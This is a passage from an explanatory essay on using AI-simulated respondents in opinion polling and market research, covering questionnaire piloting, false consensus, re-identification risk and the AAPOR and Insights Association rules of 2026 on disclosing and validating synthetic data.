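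The argument for simulation is stronger for groups that refuse surveys altogether. If nobody can interview the members of a sect, the alternative may be a journalist's guess, which is also an outsider's view and is harder to examine. Anyone can rerun a simulation with a different prompt or test it on the few facts that are known. But a simulated figure such as "23 percent of members" is easier to mistake for a finding than a journalist's guess is. *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), a contributed article in the campaign industry magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, argues that the danger lies in plausible answers, since ridiculous ones would do little harm. It cites a study in which 48 percent of the relationships estimated from AI answers differed significantly from those in human data, and nearly a third of those that differed pointed the opposite way.

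A sect member who refuses to talk to a pollster has chosen to withhold her opinion, and publishing a simulated answer attributes one to her anyway. Researchers often write about people who refuse interviews, so her refusal doesn't rule out simulation altogether, but it is a good reason never to present the simulated answer as what she thinks.

Piloting questionnaires is the least disputed use of simulated respondents. Before interviewing anyone, researchers can have a model complete a questionnaire hundreds of times to find broken routing, confusing wording and combinations of answers that lead nowhere. A model could notice that a form asks parents who have refused every vaccine which one their child had last, but it would be worse at noticing that a phrase insults them. Rothschild and colleagues warn that synthetic answers can shape a questionnaire without the researchers noticing. If no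 simulated parent objects to vaccines on religious grounds, a researcher may drop that option from the list, and real parents who hold that view will have no way to report it. A few conversations with real members of the community would prevent this for far less money than a full survey.

The main argument against replacing people with models does not depend on how accurate models are today. Recht asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. He sees nothing wrong with using a model that talks to no one to forecast, for example, who will win an election. A poll that measures what people think has to be able to find something its designers didn't expect. In 2024, some voters in Arizona and Nevada chose Donald Trump and also voted to expand abortion rights, a combination that a model working from party stereotypes would tend to miss. Pew Research Center holds that pollsters should ask real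 people even if AI learns to imitate them more accurately, because polls let people tell their leaders about their hardships and what they want done.

Defenders can fairly answer that the difference is partly one of degree, since surveys also give a group little power to surprise anyone. Outsiders write the questions, choose the possible answers and weight the results. Stromer-Galley, though worried about simulation, says that human focus groups never captured public opinion perfectly. And a system like Gallup's, with fresh interviews, would pick up some changes that a model's training data missed. But a survey respondent can still tick "other", complain about the question or hang up, and people can object in public to how somebody has portrayed them. The moderators of r/changemyview objected, and the university reversed its position on publication. Simulated members can object only when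 someone prompts them, and the model writes the objection.

False consensus is harder to excuse, because a party that hears only agreement from simulated voters may drop a policy question that divides its real ones. Human meetings also produce false consensus, and a model can at least argue for a minority position on request. Simulation is therefore useful for thinking up objections, but not for estimating how many people hold them.

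### Disclosure and validation

In June 2026, AAPOR's members amended their rules to address simulated people. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines research participants as human beings, which excludes digital twins. Under the code, researchers must label any AI-generated cases in a study and should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created through AI. The *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) shows that all of this wording is new. AAPOR expects all opinion researchers, including non-members, to follow the code.

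AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists what researchers must publish with their results. They must explain how they generated any synthetic answers, say if some "respondents" were not human, and give the number of human answers from each source. They must also state what they used AI for and at what point people checked its output, or say that they don't know. Under these rules, the Public Sentiment Institute would have to report its 373 people and 114 agents separately. The code governs only researchers, so a journalist could still leave out the distinction.

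The Insights Association, which represents American market researchers, is less strict. Its *Code in Action* says researchers should not present synthetic data as equivalent to human answers "without appropriate validation". Under that wording, a well-tested simulation could count as equivalent, whereas AAPOR's definition excludes simulations however accurate they are. Pew's practice is stricter still, since it runs simulations only as experiments.

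The rules protect small groups least when it comes to validation. AAPOR asks researchers to describe their checks but sets no pass mark, so a company could truthfully report that its simulation matched national polls and then publish a figure for flat-earthers. Rothschild and colleagues warn against this, since success at one task doesn't carry over to another. They also advise against relying on language models alone to evaluate language models. For a fringe group, the most useful number would be how many real members the researchers had questioned. The code requires researchers to supply the sample sizes behind subgroup figures only within 30 days of a request, so readers of a published result won't see that number unless someone asks for it.

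Publishing more detail also makes members of these groups easier to identify. AAPOR now requires researchers to consider whether AI tools could help someone identify a participant from released data. If a panel includes only three members of a sect and an agent is built from a long interview with one of them, anyone who questions the agent patiently might be able to identify her, even if her name appears nowhere.
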